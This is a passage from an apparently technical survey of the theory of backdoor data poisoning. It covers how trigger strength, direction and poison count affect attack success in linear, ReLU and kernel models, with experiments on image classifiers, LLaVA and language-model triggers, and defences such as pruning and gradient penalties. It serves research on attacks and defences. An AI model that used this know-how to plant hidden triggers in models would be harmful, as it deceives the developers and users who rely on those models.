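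| Training strength | Alignment with trigger | Average triggered score, test strength 4.5 | Average triggered score, test strength equal to training strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | −0.14 | −0.38 |
| 4.5 | 0.16 | +0.27 | +0.27 |
| 20.5 | 0.07 | −0.17 | +0.93 |

The last column has no peak. If the attacker can use the same trigger in training and testing, a stronger trigger is always better for the attacker in this model, although the gain levels off. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, had already found this in a simpler setting, with equal variance in all directions and no difference between the class means. In that setting, without a ridge penalty, the trigger raises the average score by 2φα²/(1 + φα²). This is the gap of 2 times the share calculated earlier, with s = 1.

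This also explains an apparent conflict with Wang and colleagues, who conclude that a longer trigger makes an attack more successful. Their theory uses the same trigger in training and testing, as do their experiments with small patches at a poison fraction of 5%. In those experiments, raising the patch's pixel value from 1 to 30, on a scale of 0 to 255, increased the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 51% to 99%.

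On handwritten digits the rate rose from 72%, at a pixel value of 1, to 99%. The 72% result fits the paper's theory poorly. The patch lay in the lower right corner, where clean digits are always dark, so even the faintest trigger should have worked. Clean accuracy also fell to 82% at that pixel value. The theorem concerns the limit of unlimited data and assumes that the learner handles the poisoned data as well as clean data, which may not hold for a network trained for a limited time on a barely visible signal.

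### The effect of direction and dose

In the formula for the squared loss, the alignment increases with G at every training strength. Flynn and colleagues conclude that the best direction for a trigger of a given length is the eigenvector of Σ with the smallest eigenvalue. If the ridge penalty is negligible, halving the standard deviation in the trigger's direction doubles the height of the peak and halves the strength at which it occurs. Flynn and colleagues checked the effect of variance by fitting ridge regression to simulated data with 300 dimensions and 5,000 examples, and the results agreed with the formula.

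Adding poisoned examples can lower the alignment when the trigger is strong. With G and M equal to 1, this happens once the training strength exceeds about 47 at a poison fraction of 0.05, or about 10 at a fraction of 0.2. With such strong triggers, the model already fits the poisoned examples almost fully. Extra false labels mainly weaken its response to the true class difference, so less weight on the trigger is enough to override that response. A lower alignment here therefore need not mean a lower success rate.

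### Why clean accuracy rises

When the trigger is very weak, a poisoned example is almost the same as a clean example with the wrong label. The model cannot fit it through the trigger, so it gives less weight to the true difference between the classes. A strong trigger lets the model fit the false label separately. In the worked example at a poison fraction of 0.05, the alignment with the class mean, w·μ, rises from 0.45 at strength zero towards 0.487 as the trigger gets stronger, which is about its value without the poisoned examples.

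This alone would not raise accuracy. A linear classifier labels by the sign of its score, so shrinking all the weights together changes no labels. Clean accuracy is

Φ(w·μ / σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the score within a class and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With unlimited data and a strong trigger, σ shrinks in step with w·μ and their ratio stays the same.

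With limited data, training also fits accidental patterns, which leave small random weights in every direction. The variance these weights add to the score grows with p/n and does not shrink when w·μ does, so the noise reduces accuracy less when w·μ is larger. Suppose μ has length 1, the variance in its direction is 1, and noise makes up a fifth of the score's variance at strength zero. If the noise stays constant, accuracy rises from 81.4% to 81.8% as w·μ goes from 0.45 to 0.487. Without noise, accuracy would be 84.1% at both values.

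Noise can realistically account for a fifth of the variance of the score. For two classes of CIFAR-10 with p/n of about 0.32, Flynn and colleagues calculated that noise accounts for 19.7% of this variance and the difference between the class means for 79.9%. Seddik and Seddik assume unlimited data, and in their model poisoning changes clean accuracy only on the order of the squared poison fraction, so this kind of noise effect cannot appear.

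### Results for other losses

The formula for the alignment, the uniqueness of the peak, the steady rise of w·μ and the advantage of the lowest-variance direction are proved only for the squared loss. For a wider family of convex losses, Flynn and colleagues proved that the alignment with the trigger reaches its maximum at some finite strength and then tends to zero, but not that it has only one peak. The family includes the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵗ), where t is the score multiplied by the label. Its slope is almost zero for examples the model already classifies with confidence, so strongly triggered examples soon stop affecting the weights. With this loss, the alignment falls at least as fast as log α/α, up to a constant.

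They also proved that, for these losses and with unlimited data, as α grows the trained weights approach those of a model that ignores the poisoned examples. If μ is an eigenvector of Σ, that model has a higher w·μ than one trained with triggers of strength zero, but this does not prove that w·μ always increases with α.

### Tests on photographs

Flynn and colleagues tested the predictions on the airplane and automobile images in CIFAR-10, using about 9,600 for training and 2,400 for testing. With a poisoning fraction of 0.05, they added a two-by-two-pixel patch to the top left corner of airplane images and relabelled them as automobiles. They trained with 20 patch strengths from 0 to 1.5 and always tested with a strength of 0.5, which raises each colour value under the patch by about 0.14 on a scale of 0 to 1.

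The first model, logistic regression (a linear classifier with the logistic loss), was trained 25 times. Clean accuracy rose steadily with training strength, while the attack's success rate rose to a peak and then fell. Artificial Gaussian data with the same means and covariance gave nearly the same curves, as did the theory. Treating photographs as Gaussian is therefore a good approximation for this linear model.

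They then trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, for 50 passes through the data, again with 25 runs per setting. Clean accuracy rose with training strength, and the attack's success rate again peaked and then declined. In a separate test, they fixed both strengths at 0.5 and used 20 eigenvectors of the covariance matrix as triggers, ranging from the direction in which the data varies least to the one in which it varies most. The attack worked best in low-variance directions.

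This last test is better evidence that variance matters than the two-dimensional simulation, because it compares many directions with very different variances at the same trigger strength. But it covers only two classes of one dataset, and the theory does not explain why a deep network should behave like a linear classifier. A ResNet's output depends on hidden units that may respond strongly to a direction in which the pixels hardly vary, or not respond to it at all.

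## Whether any hidden unit responds to the poison

An ordinary layered ReLU network can learn about the trigger from a poisoned example only if at least one unit in every hidden layer is active on that example. If every unit in a layer is inactive, the layer passes on no information about the trigger. It also blocks the gradient to the layers below, because an inactive ReLU has a slope of zero. This failure is likely in a deep network with two or three units per layer and almost impossible at ordinary widths. A unit that is active on the poisoned example but inactive on clean inputs is much less likely to arise by chance. Training often produces such a unit, but some backdoors seem to work without one.

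### Response in a random network

Suppose that the starting weights come from a distribution symmetric about zero and that the biases (the constants b in each unit's formula) start at zero. A unit is then active on an input x if w·x is above zero. The weights w and −w are equally likely, and exactly one of the two makes the unit active, so the chance is 1/2 for any nonzero input. In a layer of m units with independent weights, all of them are silent with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If at least one is active, the next layer receives a nonzero input and the same argument applies again. The chance that some unit responds in every one of L hidden layers is therefore

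(1 − 2⁻ᵐ)ᴸ.

Lu, Karniadakis and Su (2018) proved this formula for networks with zero biases in *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets*, and Rister and Rubin (2020) derived it again by the same symmetry argument in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*. Both papers concern training in general and do not mention poisoning. The values below are new calculations from the formula.

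| Units per layer | 1 hidden layer | 10 hidden layers | 100 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.000002 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.999999 | 0.99999 | 0.9999 |

The risk of no response is roughly proportional to the number of hidden layers, but each extra unit per layer cuts it by about half. For at least a 99% chance of a response, a network with 10 hidden layers needs 10 units per layer, one with 100 needs 14, and one with 1,000 needs 17.

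The formula does not depend on the trigger's strength or direction, so a random network is no more likely to miss a poisoned image than a clean one. Rister and Rubin argue that in the later layers of a deep network, either all the inputs still get a response or none do, so 50 poisoned images do not give the attacker 50 independent chances. They simulated 1,024 random networks at each size, with up to 15 units per layer and 256 layers, and passed 1,024 random inputs through each. The chance that at least one input got through approached the chance for a single input quickly as depth increased.

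Very narrow networks do fail this way. Lu and colleagues trained a ten-layer network with two units per layer to compute absolute values. In about 90% of runs, it gave the same output for every input, whichever training method they used. With nine hidden layers of that width, the formula gives a 92% chance that a particular input gets no response. In a few runs, the output was constant for only some of the inputs. This would matter for poisoning because a network could then learn the clean data and still be unable to respond to the trigger.

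### Biases and skip connections

If the biases start at random values instead of zero, a positive bias can activate a unit even when every unit in the previous layer is inactive. Lu and colleagues proved that the probability of all units in the last hidden layer being inactive then depends only on that layer's width. With three units in each of ten layers, at least one unit in the last layer is active with probability 0.88, compared with 0.26 when the biases are zero.

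This gain does not help the network learn the trigger. When a layer is silent, the activity in later layers comes entirely from the biases, so it is the same for every input that leaves that layer silent. Information about the trigger can get through only if every layer has at least one active unit, and the chance of that is still 0.26.

Skip connections help because each block in a residual network adds its input to its output, so a block whose units are all silent still passes its input on. Rister and Rubin point out that units in such a network can still fall silent, but one silent layer no longer cuts off the rest of the network. The risk then depends on the length of the shortest path through the network instead of its full depth.

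Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input using its average and spread over a group of examples, gives a weaker guarantee. It ensures that at least one example gets a response, but that example may be a clean one. Lu and colleagues found that batch normalisation can prevent a whole network from collapsing. In Rister and Rubin's simulations, however, it did not raise the share of inputs that got a response.

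All these probabilities describe the network before training. Training on clean examples changes the weights and may later make a unit respond to the poison. This rarely matters in practice, because the chance that no unit responds in a layer of 512 units, like the one in the digit network of Gu and colleagues, is 2⁻⁵¹². The responses must also differ between poisoned and clean inputs. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) bounds the width that preserves this difference from layer to layer.

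### The chance of a selective unit

The following calculation is new and unpublished. It assumes that the first hidden layer's weights are independent Gaussians with variance 1, so a unit's responses to orthogonal inputs are independent.

A unit without a bias outputs zero on any one clean input with probability 1/2, and on n clean inputs at right angles to each other with probability 2⁻ⁿ. This is about one in a thousand for ten clean inputs and about 10⁻³⁰¹ for 1,000. To respond only to the poison, the unit must also be active on it, which halves the probability again. A stronger poison doesn't change this, because the sign of w·x does not depend on the length of x.

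The chance is also 2⁻ⁿ without the right angles if the clean inputs are independent draws from a distribution symmetric about zero. It is higher for raw digit images. Their pixel values are never negative, so the images point in broadly similar directions, and a unit that is silent on one of them is more likely to be silent on the others.

A threshold makes selective units far more common. Suppose each unit has a bias of −3, so that it is active only when w·x exceeds 3, and suppose there are 1,000 clean inputs of length 1 and one poisoned input of length 3, all at right angles to one another. For a clean input, w·x has a standard deviation of 1, so the unit is inactive with probability 0.99865. It is inactive on all 1,000 with probability 0.26. For the poisoned input, the standard deviation is 3, so the unit is active with probability 0.16. A unit is therefore active on the poisoned input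 and inactive on every clean one with probability 0.041, and at least one of 100 units is selective in this way with probability 0.985.

| Threshold | Silent on all 1,000 clean inputs | Active on the poison | Both | At least one of 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.25 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.041 | 0.985 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.088 | 0.9999 |
| 6 | almost 1 | 0.02 | 0.023 | 0.90 |

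Some clean input will activate the unit if the threshold is too low, and the poison can't activate it if the threshold is too high. The best threshold rises only slowly with the number of clean inputs. With 10,000 clean inputs and a threshold of 4, each unit still has a 0.066 chance of responding to the poison and to none of the clean inputs.

Trigger strength matters a great deal. If the poisoned input has length 1, like the clean ones, and the threshold is 3, there is only a 3% chance that at least one of 100 units is selective. Seddik and Seddik show that in d dimensions, the average squared overlap between a random direction and the trigger is only 1/d of its maximum. But a random unit overlaps just as weakly with each clean input, so a longer poisoned input can still stand out.

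A real poisoned image contains a clean image as well as the trigger. Combining a trigger of length 3 with a clean image of length 1 at right angles to it changes the chance per unit only slightly, to 0.044. A unit active on one such image is also active about 74% of the time on another made from a different clean image, so it responds mostly to the trigger the two images share.

The main limitation is that the example relies on thresholds, which training has to create in most networks because their biases start at zero. The example also needs at least 1,001 dimensions for its 1,001 inputs to be at right angles to one another, but the digit images have only 784 pixels.

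### A selective unit built by hand

In *Poison as a Cure*, Chan and Ong (2019) constructed a network with one selective unit. Their clean inputs have one coordinate x₁ that carries no information about the class and d others that each carry a little. Every coordinate has variance 1. The mean of x₁ is 0, and the mean of each other coordinate is η in the positive class and −η in the negative class. The attacker takes negative inputs, sets x₁ to a large value ψ and relabels them as positive.

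The network has three ReLU units:

- The negative unit is active when the average of the d informative coordinates is below zero, and has output weight −1.
- The positive unit is active when that average is above zero, and has output weight +1.
- The trigger unit computes max(0, (x₁ − c)/d), where c is a threshold, and has a large positive output weight.

A clean input normally activates only the unit for its own class. A poisoned input activates both the trigger unit and the negative unit, since everything except x₁ still looks negative. The backdoor works only if the trigger unit outweighs the negative one.

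Suppose d = 100, η = 0.3, ψ = 6 and c = 3. On an average poisoned input, the negative unit contributes −0.3 to the score. The trigger unit outputs 0.03, so an output weight of 10 would only bring the score to zero. With a weight of 20, the average score is +0.3, and the network assigns the attacker's label to 99.9% of poisoned inputs. Clean accuracy is also about 99.9%.

The threshold preserves accuracy on clean inputs. Without it, an output weight of 10 would have the same effect on poisoned inputs, but ordinary variation in x₁ would make the network mislabel about 1.7% of clean negative inputs instead of 0.1%.

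Chan and Ong conclude that the weights of poison-detecting units are much larger than those of other units. In their example, most of this difference comes from how the units are scaled. Multiplying the trigger unit's input weight and bias by 100 and dividing its output weight by 100 leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but reduces the output weight from 20 to 0.2. A fairer measure is the length of a unit's input weight vector times the size of its output weight, which is 0.2 for the trigger unit and 0.1 for each of the other two.

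Chan and Ong chose these weights by hand, so the example does not show that training would produce them. They also trained networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 images and calculated how the loss changed with each pixel. The main pattern in these gradients looked like the trigger. This is good evidence that the trained networks were sensitive to the trigger, though many units acting together could produce the same pattern.

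### The number of outputs

The number of classes, K, has little effect on how the first training step changes the hidden units. This result comes from another new calculation, which assumes that the network converts its K outputs into probabilities, that the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label, and that all the probabilities start at 1/K.

Let vₖ be the weight from a hidden unit in the last hidden layer to output k, and let t be the attacker's label. On a poisoned example, gradient descent changes the response of an active unit in proportion to

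vₜ − (the average of all K output weights).

If this difference is positive, the step pushes the unit towards the poison and its response grows. If the difference is negative, the response shrinks. When the output weights are independent draws from a distribution symmetric about zero, with variance σ², the two cases are equally likely whatever K is. The variance of the push is

σ²(1 − 1/K).

That is 0.5σ² for two classes, 0.9σ² for ten and 0.999σ² for 1,000. The typical size of the push therefore grows by 34% from two classes to ten, but by only 5% from ten to 1,000.

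A given unit is active with probability 1/2 and, if active, is pushed up with probability 1/2. The chance that none of m units is both active and pushed up is (3/4)ᵐ, which is 5.6% for ten units and 0.3% for 20, and does not depend on K. The network can still learn the poisoned example without such a unit, because the step also raises the weight from every active unit to the attacker's output.

The 50 poisoned images in the digit example all push an active unit in the same direction, so they reinforce one another's effect on the unit's response to the trigger. The pushes from clean images depend on their class and add up to zero over all K classes. If the classes are equally common, the clean images therefore largely cancel one another's effect on the unit's response to features that all classes share. This holds only early in training, while the predictions are nearly uniform.

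Little published evidence addresses this question directly, and the clearest theoretical results concern capacity. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) proved in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* that two hidden layers can fit any N examples with K real-valued outputs if the product of their widths is about 4NK. For class labels, adding a third hidden layer with 4K units reduces the required product to about 4N. For 10,000 digit images, two layers of about 630 units are enough, as are two layers of 200 followed by one of 40. The third layer helps because the network can first encode the class as a single number and then convert it into K outputs. The first two layers therefore need not be wider when there are more classes, but the result does not show which units respond to a trigger.

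Experiments that vary the number of classes usually change other things too. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) tried to give every class its own trigger, using 12,000 poisoned images in total. With random patterns as triggers, the average attack success rate was 99.98% for 2,000 classes but only 0.03% for 4,000. With similar triggers for similar classes, it was 99.7% for 2,000 classes, 92% for 4,000 and 47% for 6,000. But the number of poisoned images per class also fell from six to three to two, and the clean dataset grew from 3 million images to almost 8 million, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the number of classes. The random triggers probably failed at 4,000 classes because each had fewer poisoned images.

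*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a success rate of 69% for a classifier with 20 classes and 36% for one with 1,000. The two tests were not designed as a controlled comparison, and neither measured the hidden units.

### Selective units in trained networks

Early defences against backdoors relied on units that respond selectively to the poison. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) removes units from the last convolutional layer, starting with those least active on clean inputs. In three backdoored networks, the attack success rate dropped sharply only after 68% to 82% of the units had been removed, while clean accuracy stayed close to its original level. The backdoor therefore depended on units that clean inputs activated relatively little. But many other units were at least as inactive on clean inputs and had no obvious role in the backdoor, so low activity alone is a poor sign that a unit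 is part of it.

*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) instead looks for units where a small disturbance makes the network show backdoor behaviour even without the trigger. Pruning these units consistently removed the backdoors. They clearly mattered to the attack, but they could also have been active on clean inputs. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) used correctly labelled poison on spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. Pruning the quietest units failed to remove the backdoor, apparently because the trigger relied on units that the network also used for clean inputs.

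*ProjLens* (2026) makes a more detailed case against dedicated trigger units. The researchers fine-tuned only the projector of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The projector is a two-layer network that converts image features into inputs for the language model. Four kinds of backdoor reached success rates between 82% and 98%. For the backdoor that made the model refuse to answer, the researchers measured how strongly and how often each hidden unit in the projector was active. The distributions for clean and triggered images were almost identical.

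That comparison could miss a few selective units among thousands, since they would barely change the overall distribution. It could also miss units that swapped activity levels, with some becoming more active on triggered images and others less. The evidence against a large group of trigger units is therefore stronger than the evidence against a single trigger unit.

*ProjLens* offers an alternative explanation. The poisoned fine-tuning shifted the projector's outputs for clean and triggered images in almost the same direction, towards the backdoor response. The size of the shift depended on the length of the image's feature vector, which the trigger altered. This kind of backdoor needs a difference in the size of the response, so no unit has to be silent on clean images. Clean images showed signs of the shift too. With the refusal backdoor, their score for the probability of the attacker's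 response rose from 13% to 51%, although the model still answered normally.

Language models can also reuse existing parts to process a trigger. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models in which a trigger phrase makes the text continue in another language. Some of the attention heads (parts of the model that move information between words) that processed the trigger also handled ordinary French and German. The trigger's representation formed early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers.

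In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested whether features that detect such triggers also cause the change of language. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, they found features that separated triggered prompts almost perfectly from translation requests and ordinary text. Many of these features had little effect on the output. Removing features from the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer rarely stopped the language switch, and strengthening them rarely caused it.

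Features in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, had more influence. In one layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best detectors for the French and German triggers had the same score, 0.946 out of 1. Yet strengthening a feature led the model to continue up to 95% of ordinary English prompts in French, and at most 7% in German. The best detector and the most effective feature may have come from different autoencoders, and the model had seen little German in training. Even so, the results show that a feature can reliably detect a trigger without being the part of the model that makes the backdoor work.

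## When the hidden layer is fixed: random-feature and kernel models

When training can change only the output weights, a network generally needs at least one hidden unit per training example to fit every possible set of labels. The output weights can make the responses of ordinary units cancel on clean inputs but not on a poisoned one, so the network can fit the poisoned example without a unit that is selective for it. These models have an exact formula for the effect of a poisoned example, which shows when the number of poisoned examples matters and when their fraction of the training set does.

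### The width needed to fit every label

Suppose a fixed layer has k units and the training set has n examples. Each unit produces a list of n outputs, one per example, and the model's predictions are a weighted sum of the k lists. These sums span at most k dimensions of the n-dimensional space of possible labels. If k is below n, the model cannot fit most sets of labels, as Benson, Damle and Townsend (2020) note in *Over-parametrized neural networks as under-determined linear systems*. Experiments in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) show the same threshold, as training error falls to zero once the model has more adjustable weights than examples.

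The 10,000 digit images would need at least 10,000 fixed units, compared with 52 ReLU units if someone could choose the hidden weights to suit the data. According to *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (2020), some set of n units is always enough if the units' nonlinear function is not a polynomial. Random units may partly duplicate one another, so a random layer can need more than n. Becchetti, Russo and Skorupinski proved in *Dimension-Free Rank Lifting from Random Hyperplane Arrangements* (2026) that about n/θ random units are enough, with high probability, if every two inputs are at least an angle θ apart and at least θ from pointing in opposite directions.

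With θ = 0.3 radians, or 17 degrees, the bound is about 33,000 units for 10,000 images, ignoring a constant factor. A weak trigger can raise the bound. If the training set contains a digit image of length 9 and a copy with a patch of strength 3, the angle between them is 0.32 radians. With a patch of strength 0.3, the angle is only 0.03 radians, and the bound is about ten times larger.

The condition on opposite directions matters for ReLU units without a constant. Benson and colleagues found that such units cannot fit every labelling of the eight corners of a cube centred on the origin, however many units there are and whatever their weights. For any two opposite corners x and −x, the difference between a unit's outputs is w·x, which is linear in x. The cube has four such pairs but only three dimensions, so the four differences satisfy the same linear equation for every unit, and the units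 cannot fit labels that break it. Digit images don't have this problem because their pixel values are never negative, so no two images point in opposite directions.

All these results concern whether a model can fit every labelling. A backdoor is a much simpler rule than 10,000 arbitrary labels, so a layer with far fewer units may learn one.

### Isolating a poison without a selective unit

In one example model, each input is a single number. The clean inputs are 0, 1, 3 and 4, and the poisoned input is 2. The fixed layer has three units: A = max(0, x − 1), B = max(0, x − 2) and C = max(0, x − 3).

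| Input | A | B | C | A − 2B + C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (poison) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

No single unit responds only to the poison. A is active on the poison but also on two clean inputs, while B and C are inactive on the poison. Yet output weights of 1, −2 and 1 produce a combined response to the poison alone, which training could use to change the poison's predicted label without changing any clean prediction.

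The same is possible in any fixed layer that can fit every labelling, since one such labelling is 1 on the poison and 0 on every clean example. This holds even though a random unit without a threshold has only a 2⁻ⁿ chance of being selective in the earlier calculation. However, the output weights may have to be very large, because the units' responses can nearly cancel on the poison as well as on the clean examples. Becchetti and colleagues also give a width that keeps the weights moderate, which for ReLU units is on the order of n/θ³, apart from logarithmic factors.

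### The exact effect of a poisoned example

Kernel ridge regression chooses the function f that minimises

Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖²

where the sum runs over the training examples. In a random-feature model, ‖f‖² is the sum of the squared output weights, up to a scale factor. Let f₀ be the function fitted to the clean data, and let p be a poisoned input with the false label t.

Since f₀ is the best fit to the clean data, any change to it raises the clean loss plus the penalty. The cheapest way to change the prediction at p by an amount Δ raises it by λΔ²/s, where

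s = K(p, p) − kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k.

K(p, p) is the poison's similarity to itself, k lists its similarities to the clean examples, K is the matrix of similarities among the clean examples, and I is the identity matrix. The subtracted term is the part of K(p, p) that the clean data explain, and s is the remainder. (In this section s no longer stands for a standard deviation.) When s is small, the model can hardly change its prediction for the poison without changing its predictions for clean inputs.

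Adding the poison to the training set adds its own squared error, so training now minimises

λΔ²/s + (t − f₀(p) − Δ)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ = s/(s + λ) × (t − f₀(p)).

The prediction therefore moves towards the false label by the fraction s/(s + λ) of the gap. With m identical copies of the poison, the squared error counts m times and the fraction becomes ms/(ms + λ). With λ = 1, it takes these values:

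| Unexplained part s | 1 copy | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

If the clean model's score is −1 and the false label is +1, the predicted class changes when the fraction exceeds one half, which happens when ms exceeds λ. With λ = 1, that takes three copies if s is 0.5 and 101 copies if s is 0.01.

Clean examples that the model cannot distinguish from the poison can produce either value of s. If there are N such examples and all the similarities are 1, then s = λ/(N + λ). With λ = 1, one such example gives s = 0.5 and 99 give s = 0.01.

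*Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) explains that kernel ridge regression makes the same predictions as Gaussian-process regression, which also estimates how uncertain those predictions are. In Gaussian-process regression, s is the variance that remains at p after fitting the clean data, so poison has the most effect where the clean data leave the prediction uncertain.

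If the poison's label is correct and the clean model already predicts it, the gap between the label and the prediction is close to zero, which fits the weak results Turner and colleagues got with correctly labelled poisons.

Width affects this fraction through s. If there are more units than clean examples, the poison usually has a part that the clean data cannot explain, so the fraction approaches 1 as the penalty shrinks to zero. If there are far fewer units than examples, s shrinks along with the penalty. For a poison that looks like a typical clean example, the fraction is then about k/n, or 1% for 100 units and 10,000 images.

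### From memorising to a working trigger

The same derivation gives the change at any other input x, such as a fresh image with the trigger:

change at x = m s(x, p)/(ms + λ) × (t − f₀(p)).

Here s(x, p) is the part of the similarity between x and the poison that the clean data do not explain. Dividing it by s gives the ratio a, the share of the change in the model's output at the poison that carries over to x. If a is close to zero, the model has memorised the poison, even if it fits the false label perfectly. The output at the fresh image x changes nearly as much as the output at the poison when a is close to 1.

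*Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (Hayase and Oh, 2022) derived this formula for one poisoned example and no penalty. *How Spurious Features Are Memorized* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2023) used the same relation to study a harmless kind of memorisation. In its setup, each training image has its own border of random noise, and the trained model is then shown only the border. If the model recovers the image's label, it has linked the label to the noise.

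Bombari and Mondelli proved that for lazy networks with one hidden layer, *a* approaches a constant that depends on the noise's share of the input and on the units' nonlinear function. The constant is the share squared for one function they tested and the share to the eighth power for another. When noise makes up half the input, these constants are 0.25 and about 0.004. On digits and photographs, the function with the lower constant led to less memorisation, as predicted.

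In their experiments, memorisation also weakened as the training set grew, because the model predicted each label better without having seen that example, so training on the example made less difference. Poison with false labels does not weaken in this way, because a better clean model predicts the correct label more confidently, which puts its prediction further from the false label.

Attackers normally put the trigger on many different images instead of copying one. The following calculation for that case is new and unpublished. Suppose that the ratio a is the same between any two triggered images, including fresh ones, that s and the gap are also the same for all of them, and that there is no ridge penalty. The model then fits every poisoned image exactly, and a fresh triggered image moves towards the false label by the fraction

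ma/(1 − a + ma).

| Poison count m | Fraction on the poisoned images | Fraction on a fresh triggered image, a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.83 |

With one poisoned image, the model almost purely memorises it. As the number of poisoned images grows, the model relies more on what they share, and the trigger starts to work on new images at about m = 1/a. Training error is zero throughout, so it cannot be used to detect this shift. The model's capacity is also the same in every row. The shift occurs because training finds the solution with the smallest weights, which favours the shared trigger over separate memories as the count grows.

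### When the count matters and when the fraction does

Dataset size does not appear in ms/(ms + λ). If the total penalty λ is fixed and adding clean data does not lower s, only the number of poisoned copies matters. With s = 0.5 and λ = 1, ten copies close 83% of the gap whether there are 10,000 clean examples or a million.

Many papers instead minimise the average loss plus a fixed penalty. Multiplying everything by n shows that this is the same as a total penalty of n times that amount. If we call the fixed penalty c, the formula becomes

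ms/(ms + nc) = φs/(φs + c)

where φ = m/n is the poison fraction. The count has dropped out, and a dataset 100 times larger needs 100 times as much poison for the same effect.

Both Flynn et al. and Granziol and Flynn average the loss, which is one reason their results depend on the poison fraction. In the Gaussian-process interpretation, the total penalty equals the assumed variance of the label noise (*Connections and Equivalences between the Nyström Method and Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (2021) gives the conversion). A fixed penalty on the average loss therefore amounts to assuming noisier labels in larger datasets.

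More clean data can also make the fraction decisive by lowering s. In a linear model, let α be the trigger strength and σ² the variance of clean inputs in the trigger's direction. The trigger closes the following share of the gap:

mα²/(mα² + λ + nσ²).

Increasing either λ or nσ² reduces the poison's effect. When nσ² is much larger than λ, the share is the one derived earlier from the variance of the clean data. The next table gives the share for 50 poisoned images and a trigger strength of 3, as in the digit example.

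| Clean variation σ | Total penalty λ | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 0 | n/100 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.04 |

Only the first row depends on the count alone. That result holds only if the total penalty is fixed and clean inputs do not vary in the trigger direction. A patch over pixels that are always dark meets the second condition, but a pattern that also occurs in ordinary photographs does not.

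In these formulas, a larger penalty always reduces the movement towards the false label, but it does not always reduce the attack success rate. In Granziol and Flynn's linear model, with about 1% of examples poisoned and a ratio of dimensions to examples like that of the standard digit dataset, a larger penalty tended to make the attack more successful. The penalty weakens the trigger's effect on the score, but it weakens the random part more, so the trigger determines the label more often.

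### Granziol's model of cloned poisons

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, uses kernel ridge regression as a model of wide neural networks. For a cluster of m nearly identical poisons at a point ζ, the change in score at a triggered input x is

K(x, ζ) × t × m/(nλ + m K(ζ, ζ)).

Here λ is the penalty on the average loss, so nλ is the total penalty. The effect first grows in proportion to the number of poisons and then levels off.

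Granziol's formula assumes that the poisons form a tight cluster and that their interaction with the clean data is negligible. It therefore uses the poison's whole self-similarity K(ζ, ζ) in place of s in the exact update, and the false label t in place of the gap. The result is accurate if the clean data have almost no similarity to the poison, but can be far too high otherwise. For the poison that was indistinguishable to the model from 99 clean examples, with a total penalty of 1, the formula gives a change of 0.5. The exact change is about 0.02, even though the gap is close to 2.

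Granziol tested the clustering assumption on a network trained on CIFAR-10 with a poison fraction of 1%. In the last layer before the output, triggered images from the nine non-target classes were 0.2 to 0.3 times as far from the centre of the target class as clean images from the same classes, and they were less spread out. This supports the assumption of a tight cluster but counts against the assumption of negligible interaction, because the cluster lies close to clean images of the target class. The network also learned its features from the poisoned data, whereas the kernel in the theory is fixed.

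As a defence, Granziol proposes penalising the input gradient, which measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the input. In the kernel model, this lowers the effective degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent patterns the model can fit. For linear models, it amounts to a larger ridge penalty. For a kernel whose similarity falls off with distance in a bell-shaped curve, the penalty has the effect of widening that curve, so the model treats inputs that are further apart as similar, and small differences become harder to learn.

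The experiments used 110-layer ResNets, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) with a small L-shaped trigger. A stronger gradient penalty generally lowered the attack success rate but always lowered test accuracy too. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images made the penalty much more effective. The following results are for training with these changes and with 2% of the images outside the target class poisoned.

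| Penalty strength | Clean accuracy, 90 passes | Attack success, 90 passes | Clean accuracy, 450 passes | Attack success, 450 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

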